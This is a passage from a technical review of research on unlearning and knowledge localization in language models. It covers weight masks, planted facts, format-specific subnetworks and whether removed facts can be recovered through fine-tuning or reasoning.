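The oracle's high precision also follows from its design, since it can't change a weight outside the true region. It is below 1 presumably because the oracle left some weights inside the region nearly unchanged. If it changed 83% of them and the others tied with the weights outside, the AUC would be 0.83 + 0.17/2 ≈ 0.915. What the oracle erased and what it spared are therefore more informative than its precision. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while the oracle lowered them by at most 1.5. But the oracle wasn't always better at forgetting,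 since SimNPO left fewer correct tokens on phone numbers in both models.

### Does the right location make forgetting last?

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the deleted information. They briefly trained the models to answer questions about other made-up people, asked about each forgotten person 200 times, and counted a leak if the correct detail appeared even once. Models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, those treated with SimNPO leaked some, and those treated with the oracle leaked the fewest. The researchers take this as a sign that precise changes erase information, while imprecise ones only hide it.

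The result doesn't hold for every kind of detail. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, despite its chance-level precision. The larger model also leaked less in general, so the attack may have been too weak to reveal differences there.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the oracle differs from SimNPO in two ways. It uses the known location of the right weights, and it also has a different training objective, which raises the loss on the data to forget while lowering it on the data to retain. Boglioni and colleagues don't report what happens when they apply the same objective to a random 15% of the weights. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the oracle's success comes from the location.

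An earlier study, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), controlled where a model learned facts and found no benefit from targeting that location to remove them. The researchers first trained all of the model's weights on questions and answers about fictitious authors. They then taught it about more fictitious authors while changing only the outgoing weights of a random 10% of the MLP neurons. Finally, they tried to make the model forget these additional authors by changing either the same 10% or another random 10% that had played no part in learning them.

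For each result, they measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention by mixing the weights of the model before and after unlearning in 21 proportions, plotting retention against forgetting, and taking the area under the curve. A method that removed all the targeted knowledge and nothing else would score 1. The table gives averages over five random seeds for four unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B, random region | Llama-3.1-8B, true region | OLMo-2-7B, random region | OLMo-2-7B, true region |
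|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The true region did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. None of the differences was statistically significant (all *p* > 0.3). With only five seeds, a small advantage could have gone undetected, but a large one probably would not have. A smaller test with made-up personal records gave a similar result, 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for a random one.

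Lee and colleagues also considered whether the unlearning methods had caused this result, since these methods use only the model's answers. So they trained the chosen weights to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned about the further authors. Training the random region worked about as well as training the true one. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of weights.

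### Can both results be right?

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Lee and colleagues didn't try to recover the forgotten answers. Changing the wrong region might hide a fact as well as changing the right one, but leave in place the weight changes that originally stored it, so later training could use them to restore it. In that case, targeting the true location would hide the fact about equally well but make it much harder to recover. LACUNA's results for email addresses fit this explanation, but those for phone and licence numbers give it little support.

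The two setups also differ in where the facts to retain are stored. LACUNA confines them to weights that the oracle can't change, which helps the oracle spare them. In Lee and colleagues' models, facts about the first group of authors could be stored in any of the weights, including the 10% later trained on facts about the other authors. Changing the true region could therefore harm retained facts just as much as changing a random region. This is closer to an ordinary language model, where facts aren't confined to separate weights.

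An experiment could settle much of this by applying the oracle's objective in LACUNA to the true 15% of the weights, to several random 15% selections, and to all the weights, then attempting the same recovery on each. If the random selections leaked more than the true 15%, the location would have to be the reason.

The study by Lee and colleagues is the more worrying of the two for weight masks. It shows that changing weights that played no part in learning a fact can suppress that fact, and that this damages other facts no more than changing the right weights does. A mask has less freedom than the methods they tested because it can only set weights to zero. Chang and colleagues argue that, for this reason, deleting a fact by removal is better evidence of its location than editing it successfully. That is plausible for a few hundred neurons, but less convincing when a mask is trained for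 thousands of steps to find a combination that works among 42 million weights.

### Judging a location by the outcome

Even when the true location is unknown, researchers can check whether changing the selected weights works better than changing other weights. Lee and colleagues did this for three localization methods, including MemFlex, before turning to their planted facts. All three methods, when limited to selecting 10% of the MLP neurons, gave a worse trade-off than a random 10% in both models. WAGLE, another of the three, was then compared with random selection in three follow-up tests. It did slightly better on the same measure in two tests and slightly worse in one. It did worse in all three on a second measure, which compares forgetting at a fixed level of general ability.

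Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, made a similar comparison using circuits, the sets of connected components that a task depends on. They trained Mistral-7B on tasks such as arithmetic, updating only the components in the circuit or the same number of random ones. Both worked better than updating the whole model, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random components. Their explanation is that training moves a task to other components, so a circuit identified before training soon becomes outdated.

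Changing the circuit worked slightly better than changing random components when making a model forget facts about biology. The error rate on those facts rose to 73.6%, compared with 71.6% for random components, and accuracy on an unrelated test was 45.7% instead of 44.1%. The proposed explanation is that MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge and their role changes less during training. Training can make a circuit's known location outdated, but this doesn't affect weight masks directly, because removing weights involves no further training. Still, an advantage of two percentage points over random selection is weak evidence that the circuit marks where the facts are.

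### How natural is a planted fact?

Planting a fact in a random selection of weights gives researchers a known location, but the model learns the fact in an unusual way. In ordinary training, every weight can change in response to every fact. When a fact is planted, only the selected weights can change, even if they are poorly suited to storing it.

LACUNA gives some idea of how unsuitable the assigned weights can be. Boglioni and colleagues also tried giving each group 1% or 2% of the weights, and neither model learned the personal details to a usable degree. In the larger model, 1% is still tens of millions of weights for 200 people, far more than needed according to the storage estimates in the section on size. Even with 5%, the models learned fewer details than when all the weights could change. Without this restriction, training would probably have stored the information elsewhere, where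 it might be easier or harder to find.

The planted region also marks only where the model changed. To answer a question about someone's email address, the model uses many other weights to process the name, recognize the question and produce the answer. If a method selects some of these weights, LACUNA counts them as errors even though the model needs them. This is reasonable for a test of storage, but a low score doesn't mean that the selected weights are irrelevant.

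### What a fair test of suppression masks would need

LACUNA scores the changes that unlearning methods make to weights, and Boglioni and colleagues didn't include a learned suppression mask among the methods they compared. In principle, such masks suit the test well because they select individual weights. Researchers could train one to suppress the details in the forget groups, use the retain groups as control facts, and compare the selected weights with the true 15%.

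The usual AUC would be misleading, though, if they computed it from the finished mask. For a list of zeros and ones, it equals

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2},$$

where *t* is the share of the true region that the mask removes and *f* the share of the other weights. Suppose a mask removes 1.4% of the weights, like the average WordNet mask, and all of them lie in the true region. It then removes 9.3% of that region and nothing else, for an AUC of only 0.547. If half of its weights were in the region, more than three times as many as by chance, the AUC would be 0.519, barely above SimNPO's score. The share of removed weights that lie in the true region would be a more useful measure, with 15% as the chance level. Alternatively, researchers could calculate the AUC from the mask's logits, which also rank the weights that the mask leaves in the model.

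Even a perfect search might avoid the planted weights, because a mask can remove a weight but can't restore its earlier value. Suppose planting changed a weight from 0.30 to 0.32. An unlearning method can move it back by 0.02, but a mask has to set it to zero, a change sixteen times as large that also removes whatever the weight did before. The maintenance losses penalize this if other knowledge depends on the weight. A mask trained for selective suppression could therefore do better by interrupting the recall of the planted facts somewhere else. To distinguish this from a failed search, researchers would also have to remove random parts of the true region and measure how selectively that suppresses the planted facts.

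## Does one subnetwork serve every way of asking for the same fact?

Bayazit and colleagues tested their masks on new wordings, but every wording was a sentence for the model to complete. A mask that blocks a fact only in sentence completion could pass this test and still let the model answer other kinds of question about the fact correctly. Elhelo and colleagues asked for the same facts in several formats, such as open questions and true-or-false statements, and trained a separate mask for each fact in each format. Their masks made a model fail in one format while it still answered correctly in the others. They conclude that language models encode a fact separately for different formats, unlike a database, where every query reads the same record.

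### A mask for each fact and format

The facts belong to five relations: a country's capital, a country's official language, the country of a landmark, the city of a company's headquarters, and a musician's instrument. For (France, capital-of, Paris), the formats are:

- an open question, "What is the capital city of France?"
- a sentence with a blank to fill
- a choice of four cities
- a choice of two cities, where the model must pick the one that is not the capital
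- a statement to judge true or false
- a two-step question about the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark

The model has to write the answer in the open, blank and two-step formats, but only choose one in the others. Three of the five relations have two-step questions.

Elhelo and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (9 and 27 billion). They kept only facts that the model answered reliably in every format, which left 437 for masking in the three smaller models. For each format they wrote ten wordings, dropped the three on which the model did worst, trained the masks on five and tested them on the remaining two. They also held out a quarter of the other facts for testing.

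The masks select whole attention heads and MLP neurons, although neuron masks had preserved control facts poorly in GPT-2. Training minimizes a sum of losses for necessity, sufficiency, specificity and sparsity. All but the sparsity loss use *p*, the probability of the first token of the right answer.

For necessity, suppose the mask is for France's capital as an open question. The program switches off the selected components and computes

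$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = (p_{\text{removed}} - \tau)^2,$$

where τ is the chance level: 0 if the model has to write the answer, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for two. This loss acts directly on "Paris", while the suppression loss for GPT-2 flattened the whole prediction. In the choosing formats, an extra term pushes up the wrong options, so that the model gives a wrong answer instead of losing its ability to handle the format.

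For sufficiency, the program saves the selected components' outputs on the intact question and patches them into a run on the prompt without "France", as in the test described in the first section. The loss is smallest when "Paris" gets its original probability back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = (p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}})^2.$$

The specificity loss covers other facts in the same format, such as an open question about Germany's capital, and France's capital in the other formats. For removal, it is

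$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = \underset{\text{other facts}}{\text{mean}}\,(p_{\text{removed}} - p_{\text{original}})^2 + \sum_{\text{other formats}} (p_{\text{removed}} - p_{\text{original}})^2.$$

Matching terms for patching penalize the mask if its saved outputs restore any of these other answers.

### What removal destroys and patching restores

In tests of OLMo-2-7B on official languages, removing a mask's components lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. If the model had only two options and started near 100% accuracy, even the 29% drop would remove more than half of its advantage over guessing, which would score 50%.

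Elhelo and colleagues measure patching by the share of lost accuracy it restores. If accuracy is 95% on intact prompts, 5% on corrupted ones and 77% after patching, the restored share is (77 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 80%. In the same experiment, patching restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy for the targeted fact and format, and little for anything else. A value above 100% means the model did slightly better on patched prompts than on intact ones.

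The other relations and models gave similar results. For Gemma-2-27B, Elhelo and colleagues raised the weight on sparsity from 10 to 100 and trained masks for 21 capitals and 21 official languages. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% on the targets and changed by at most 2% elsewhere. Patching restored 49% to 100% of the accuracy on the targets and no more than 17% elsewhere, except that masks for filling in an official language also restored 45% on open questions. Both formats require the model to name the language, so some overlap is unsurprising.

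These tests used new wordings and new control facts, so the masks' selectivity doesn't depend on the exact training prompts. But training protected the fact in every other format tested, so the results don't show whether a mask for open questions would also preserve the fact in a format left out of training.

### Formats that are harder to separate

To compare formats, Elhelo and colleagues give each mask an entanglement score:

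$$\text{Ent} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1 - \text{drop on target}) + \text{change on other facts} + \text{change in other formats}\big].$$

The drop and the changes are given as shares of the model's accuracy above chance. A mask that removes its target and affects nothing else scores 0. The table shows averages over the three smaller models and all relations that have the format.

| Format | Entanglement |
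|---|---|
| Two-step question | 0.09 |
| Open question | 0.12 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.13 |
| Choose the right answer from four | 0.15 |
| Choose the wrong answer from two | 0.24 |
| True or false | 0.25 |

The average is 0.11 for writing an answer and 0.21 for choosing one. Most of this difference comes from the two formats with only two options, since the four-option format scores nearly as low as filling in a blank.

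A mask can score high without damaging other formats. One that lowers the target by 40% and changes nothing else scores 0.2 solely because its suppression is weak. Weak suppression can indicate shared components, because the specificity loss discourages removing more when that would hurt other answers. It could also mean that the search did badly on that format.

In a more direct test on two relations in OLMo-2-7B, Elhelo and colleagues trained a separate mask for every ordered pair of formats, targeting the first format and protecting only the second. Average scores were 0.06 to 0.12 for masks that targeted a writing format and 0.11 to 0.25 for those that targeted a choosing format. Researchers could also test each mask on the formats it didn't protect, which could help show how masks affect formats they weren't trained on.

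### Facts that emerge at different times

If all formats drew on one store, a model should know a fact in a given format by the time it has mastered that format and learned the fact in another. Elhelo and colleagues tested this on 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in training. They counted a fact as known in a format once the right answer's average probability, rescaled so that chance is 0, passed 0.6. They counted a format as mastered once the model knew at least 25% of the facts in it.

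This experiment replaced two-step questions with plain sentences to complete, such as "The capital city of France is". Of 1,380 combinations of a fact and a format, 1,031 allowed a fair test, and the fact emerged late or never in 47.9% of these. The figure for a model with 32 billion parameters was 50.3%.

| Format | Model masters the format | Facts that emerge on time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
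| Fill in the blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Choose the right answer from four | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Choose the wrong answer from two | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | final stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

The low threshold for mastering a format makes many of these failures almost inevitable. If the model improves gradually, it may still be missing nearly three quarters of the facts in a format when it passes the 25% mark. Any missing facts that it already knows in another format count as failures, even if it learns them in this format by the next checkpoint. Raising the threshold for knowing a fact to 0.8 lowered the failure rate to 33.5% in the larger model, though not in the smaller one, but it doesn't address this problem.

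Facts known in a writing format emerged on time in other formats in 40% to 90% of cases. For facts known in a choosing format, the range was 3% to 42%, excluding true-or-false statements as the target format. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge of a fact than writing it. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for separate stores, because a single faint memory of France's capital could be enough to pick Paris from four cities but not to produce the name.

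They also tested whether the log-probability of the right answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format, as they would expect from a shared store. These two terms didn't fully account for it in the final 7B model, where 23% of the variance came from particular combinations of fact and format, up from 4% early in training.

A single store could also produce this result. Suppose the probability of the right answer is σ(strength − difficulty), where each fact has one strength and each format has one difficulty. Let the strength be 4 for a strong fact and 0 for a weak one, and the difficulty be 0 for an easy format and 4 for a hard one. Moving from the easy format to the hard one then lowers the log-probability by 0.7 for the strong fact and by 3.3 for the weak one. The effects of fact and format on log-probability are therefore not additive, even though neither fact has a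 separate version for each format.

### Answering after reasoning

Models often answer better if they first write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking to Recall* that this helps even with simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that, in models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–15% of the facts it had never encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly improves access to what the model already stores.

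Elhelo and colleagues propose that reasoning helps partly by using components that serve other formats. To test this, they applied their masks and let the models write up to 200 tokens of reasoning before answering. For landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing a fact's components for the tested format lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% without reasoning and by 12% to 30% with it. They then removed the components for a different format, choosing the one whose removal lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy fell by at most 8% without reasoning, but by 11% to 31% with it.

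The second result is more informative because it shows that reasoning can depend on components that direct answering hardly needs. However, any damage has more chances to cause a mistake in a long text, and the comparison uses the worst case for each fact. Removing the same number of random components from the same layers would show how much of the effect comes from long texts being easier to disrupt.

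The recovery with reasoning could also be explained without a second copy of the fact. The masks were found using prompts that ask for an immediate answer, so they may not fit the new wording of a request to think step by step. The model might also generate related facts that help it retrieve the answer, or benefit from the additional computation.

### Do separate masks mean separate storage?

The losses strongly favor a separate subnetwork for each format. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 in all six formats for France's capital, and a mask erases the fact completely. The necessity loss for the open question falls by 0.90, but the specificity loss rises by 2.70, because the probability also drops to zero in the two other formats where the model writes the answer and to chance in the three where it chooses one. If one set of components held the fact for every format,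 training would steer the mask away from it.

This alone doesn't refute the conclusion. Elhelo and colleagues argue that selective masks exist, and that a search couldn't have found them otherwise, however strongly it favored them. They also point out that if the model had a shared store of facts and separate machinery for each format, removing a fact from the store should damage it in every format, and removing the machinery for open questions should damage every fact in that format. They observed neither effect. In their view, whatever the masks remove must be specific to both the fact and the format, and it matters little whether one calls it storage or access.

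But a mask could remove part of a store that all formats share, along with part of the machinery that all facts share in one format. Suppose "Paris" leads its only rival by 6 points in the model's raw scores, and the correct answer for every other fact has the same lead. Damage to the store lowers the lead for France's capital by 4 points in every format, and damage to the open-question machinery lowers the lead for every fact by 4 points in that format. Only the answer to the open question about France's capital changes, because its lead falls by 8 points and all other leads fall by at most 4.

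| | Lead in score | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 6 | 99.8% |
| Other facts as open questions, or France in other formats | 2 | 88.1% |
| France as an open question | −2 | 11.9% |

The model now gets only the targeted question wrong, so an accuracy test would show no side effects. Training would also favor this mask, since the necessity loss falls by 0.98 while the specificity loss for removal rises by only about 0.08. Measuring how far the raw scores fall, rather than how often the answer changes, could distinguish this case from separate storage. Patching has the same weakness if the score recovers too little to change the answer.

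The main experiment also forced the masks for a fact to be disjoint. Elhelo and colleagues trained them one after another, in random order, and excluded every component that an earlier mask had selected. Without this rule, the masks worked about as well and still had an average overlap of only 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for attention heads. For two masks of the same size, an overlap of 0.05 means they share about 10% of their neurons, compared with 0.8% for random sets from the same layers. The rule therefore didn't cause the separation, but the specificity loss was still in place and may have caused it.

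A low overlap between formats is also hard to interpret unless we know how much two masks overlap for the same fact in the same format. In GPT-2 small, changing only the random seed left an overlap of 3–4% between weight masks and 34–44% between neuron masks. Elhelo and colleagues don't report this control for their masks. If their masks overlap by 40% across seeds, then 5% across formats is good evidence that format matters, but if they overlap by only 5% across seeds too, the low figure isn't evidence that format matters.

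Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish how many sets of components encode a fact, either within one format or across formats. They suggest repeating the search within a format while excluding the components already found. They also caution that restoring the answer doesn't guarantee that a set fully encodes the fact, because other parameters may contribute in ways the masks don't capture.

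### Different components, same computation

Different sets of neurons can have the same effect on a single question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the hero often made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where copying all 12 changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

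Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Elhelo and colleagues chose facts on which their models performed well, so they may have encountered fewer alternatives.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that switching neurons off can weaken the right answer even when they carry nothing specific to that fact. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capitals by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same whatever the country. The masks of Elhelo and colleagues can't consist only of such neurons, since removing what a mask selects spares other facts in the same format, but some could be among the thousands of neurons in a mask.

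Networks can also appear to have specialized parts when they don't. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but circuits found with one kind of token generally worked on the other. Repeated searches on equally common tokens also gave different circuits. The researchers call this "phantom specialization" and recommend testing every circuit under every condition before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

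Elhelo and colleagues tested this by patching a mask's components into the other formats, which mostly failed to restore the answer. This isn't strong evidence that different formats use different subnetworks, because the specificity loss penalizes any mask that restores the same fact in another format. The masks were therefore trained to fail the transfer test. A better experiment would drop the loss terms for other formats, keep those for necessity, sufficiency and other facts, and then test whether the masks transfer.

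Unlearning studies that don't search for special components also suggest that format matters. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that training a model to forget knowledge in one form often leaves it largely intact in others. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), forgetting was stronger on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in questions, and it carried over poorly to new phrasings. These results are consistent with separate encodings for different formats, but a model could also learn to avoid an answer in one format without changing an encoding that all formats share.

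### Two conflicting answers

A model can also learn two incompatible versions of a fact. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on biographies of invented people, some of whom had two biographies that named different universities or employers. In GPT-2 XL, predictions for people with and without a conflict developed similarly until layer 40 of 48. After that, predictions for people with two biographies became less certain, perhaps because the second answer began to compete only then.

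Pham and colleagues then looked for attention heads that supported only one of the two answers. Switching off the heads supporting the model's current answer made the model give the other one in 67% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With real-world facts, this worked in only 20% to 51% of cases. The researchers suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing answers and that the stronger signal determines the output, but they don't regard this as proven.

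This is limited evidence for separate storage. "Studied at university A" and "studied at university B" are different facts, so different heads could naturally support them. Pham and colleagues also selected heads by their contribution to the first token of one answer, which favors heads that help write a particular name. They intervened only on attention, so the MLP layers could hold both answers in the same place.

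### The same fact in several languages

Questions about the same fact can differ in language as well as format. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used questions that a mixture-of-experts model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Such models replace the usual MLP layer with many small ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that the model used more when it answered correctly, then switched those experts off and asked the question again in every language.

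| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the model | 5,760 | 6,144 |
| Average number switched off | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost with another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost with random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The experts are clearly important for their own question, since disabling those for other questions did little more damage than disabling random ones. With a question's own experts disabled, GLM-4.5-Air failed in every language on 69 of 381 questions. This suggests that the model uses at least some of the same components to recall a fact in different languages, the opposite of what Elhelo and colleagues report for formats.

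The methods could account for much of the contrast. Bandarkar and colleagues assume that knowledge is mostly independent of language and look for experts shared by the successful languages. Elhelo and colleagues penalize components shared across formats. Because each method is designed to find the pattern reported, a fair comparison would apply both to the same model, once across languages and once across formats.

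Bandarkar and colleagues also say that the experts they identified may support retrieval without storing the fact. In brief trials, making the model use these experts more often did not help it answer in the languages where it had failed. The method can't be applied to facts that a model knows in every language, and it worked much less well when the model was right in more than 80% of languages. Facts known this widely are the closest to the well-known facts that Elhelo and colleagues chose.

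*Skill Issue* (2026), however, cites earlier findings that models often store a fact twice even when they answer consistently across languages. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), Blum, Filippova and colleagues show that a model can store a fact once for both languages or separately for each, and that the training data can determine which happens. They trained small transformers, typically with about 2 million parameters, on facts about invented people in two artificial languages. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

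The models that transferred well had developed similar internal representations of a fact in both languages early in training. Models were more likely to form separate representations when the language was easy to recognize and helped predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. Making the languages harder to tell apart improved transfer, as did balancing how often each answer appeared in the two languages.

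The same approach could answer much of the question about formats. Researchers could train small models on facts that appear in one format or in several, and vary how much the format reveals about the answer. If the search and its losses stayed the same and training on mixed formats made a fact's masks overlap more across formats, the increase would have to come from how the models had learned the fact.

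## Is the removed knowledge gone, or only harder to reach?

If a mask only blocks access to a fact that is still stored in other weights, further training might teach the model another way to reach it. Elhelo and colleagues found that even without further training, a masked model recovered much of its lost accuracy when it was allowed to reason before answering.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, distinguishes removal, which eliminates the knowledge, from suppression, which leaves it in place and changes only the model's behaviour. It classes methods that locate and prune weights as suppression. It defines ideal unlearning as producing the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same standard to recovery. Fine-tuning on harmless text shouldn't make a model state something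 it never learned, but it tends to bring back forgotten content in models that have only been through unlearning.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 after the removal

Bayazit and colleagues tested recovery with CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions built from ConceptNet. Of the 1,221 test questions, 572 have a single-token answer, and for 363 of these they could also identify the matching ConceptNet relation. They trained masks for GPT-2 small to suppress the triples behind these 363 questions, using the rest of their ConceptNet collection as control facts. This target group is about ten times as large as the ConceptNet groups in the main experiments.

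After removing the subnetwork, they trained the remaining model on the benchmark's training questions in three ways. Head tuning freezes GPT-2 and trains only a small added layer that scores the five options. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also freezes GPT-2's weights but adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, to matrices in every block. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, including those the mask set to zero. The table shows the intact model's accuracy on the 363 questions after the same training, and the change in percentage points with each kind of mask, averaged over three seeds. The random mask removes as many weights as the trained weight mask.

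| Training | Intact model | Weight mask | Neuron mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 37.2% | −14.4 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| LoRA | 48.7% | −4.0 | +1.3 | −1.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8% | −3.6 | +1.5 | +2.4 |

Guessing would score 20%, so with head tuning the weight mask removes 84% of the model's advantage over guessing. It removes only about 15% with the other two methods, which can change more than the output layer. With the neuron mask, those two methods show no loss at all, and Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the model either still had the knowledge or recovered it during fine-tuning.

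The loss with head tuning is good evidence that the mask affects more than the sentences it was trained on, because multiple-choice questions look quite different from "A wine comprises of a fruit". General damage to the model can't explain the loss. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) warns that a pruned model may do badly because it no longer responds coherently, not only because it has lost knowledge, but GPT-2's accuracy on the 1,241 development questions, which the mask didn't target, fell by less than 2 points with all three training methods.

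With the weight mask, accuracy on the 858 untargeted test questions fell by 3.6 points after head tuning, 2.2 after LoRA and 5.8 after full fine-tuning. These changes are calculated from the accuracies that Bayazit and colleagues report for the whole test set and for the 363 targeted questions. After full fine-tuning, accuracy fell more on the untargeted questions than on the targeted ones, so the remaining loss no longer looks specific to the removed facts.

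The choice of target triples could also explain part of the head-tuning result. The mask was trained against the right answer to each question but not against the wrong ones. A mask that made the right answers' words less likely in general would lower accuracy on these questions, even if the model still connected each word with the right subject. Researchers could check this by training a mask on the wrong options instead. If accuracy then rose, the mask would be acting on the words.

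### How the model could recover

The small losses after LoRA and full fine-tuning don't show that the facts survived in the remaining weights. Training could have made surviving facts accessible again, but it could also have taught the model similar facts from the training questions, or cues that help it pick the right option without knowing the fact.

It could also have refilled the gaps. Full fine-tuning can give the removed weights new values. Ordinary LoRA can have the same effect, because its correction applies to a whole matrix, including the positions that the mask set to zero. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for pruned reasoning models:

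$$\widetilde{W} = \widehat{W} + s\,(PQ \odot \Omega).$$

*Ŵ* is the pruned matrix, *PQ* is the LoRA correction and *s* scales it. Ω has a one for each remaining weight and a zero for each pruned one. The operator ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, so the pruned weights stay at zero. If GPT-2 regained its accuracy under this restriction, it must have done so through the weights the mask left in place.

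### Two halves of the same test

Bayazit and colleagues also randomly split the 363 questions into two halves that share no triples, and trained a separate weight mask for each half. If a mask is specific to its facts, it should mainly lower accuracy on its own half. The next table gives the changes in accuracy after head tuning, from starting values of 37.9% on the first half and 36.4% on the second.

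| Weights removed | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Mask for the first half | −15.1 | −7.0 |
| Random mask of the same size | −1.8 | −8.0 |
| Mask for the second half | −7.3 | −9.9 |
| Random mask of the same size | −2.3 | −6.2 |

The mask for the first half looks specific. It lowers the score on its own half by 13.4 points more than random removal does, and on the other half by slightly less than random removal does. The mask for the second half doesn't look specific, because compared with random removal it lowers the score by an extra 3.7 points on its own half and an extra 5.0 on the other.

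A mask's own half loses 3.6 points more than the other half, averaged over both masks and all three training methods. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the damage is specific to the removed knowledge. For the random masks, which can't be specific to either half, the same difference averages −0.4 points, but individual results range from −6.3 to +5.1.

Swings of this size are normal with about 181 questions in each half. An accuracy of 37% then has a standard error of

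$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{181}} \approx 3.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The standard error of a change in accuracy depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong. If 30% switch, it is about √(0.30/181), or 4.1 points, and the difference between the changes in the two halves has a standard error of 5.8 points. For the first mask, this difference is about 8 points, only 1.4 standard errors from zero. Averaging over three seeds makes the true error somewhat smaller but can't remove the part that comes from having so few questions.

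Comparing the two masks on the same questions is fairer, because one half of the questions may be more fragile than the other. The first half loses 7.8 points more with its own mask than with the other mask, and the second half loses 3.0 points more with its own. The average difference is 5.4 points, with an error of about 2.9.

The experiment therefore shows fairly clearly that the first mask harms its own questions more than random removal does, since the 13.4-point difference is more than three standard errors. It provides only weak evidence that the masks harm their own facts more than other facts of the same kind. The evidence is no stronger after LoRA and full fine-tuning. For example, on all 363 questions after LoRA, the drop from the weight mask is 2.2 points larger than the drop from the random mask, which is less than one standard error.

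### Relearning what was removed

When discussing recovery, Bayazit and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), which studies it in DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. Lo and colleagues first trained the models to find and classify names in text. They then ranked all the neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names, removed the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

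DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the removal. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. Before the removal, the neurons most closely tied to place names were concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common in layer 4. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. Lo and colleagues think neurons that already represented something similar are the most likely to come to represent a removed concept, though they warn that the relationship isn't clear.

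The retraining data labelled place names, so DistilBERT could have relearned the concept from these examples instead of recovering what it had kept. The results for DistilGPT2 raise another doubt, because the neurons ranked as most closely tied to place names were evidently not the ones the model needed most. Removing them lowered its F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The model recovered faster after the targeted removal, but it also had much less to recover.

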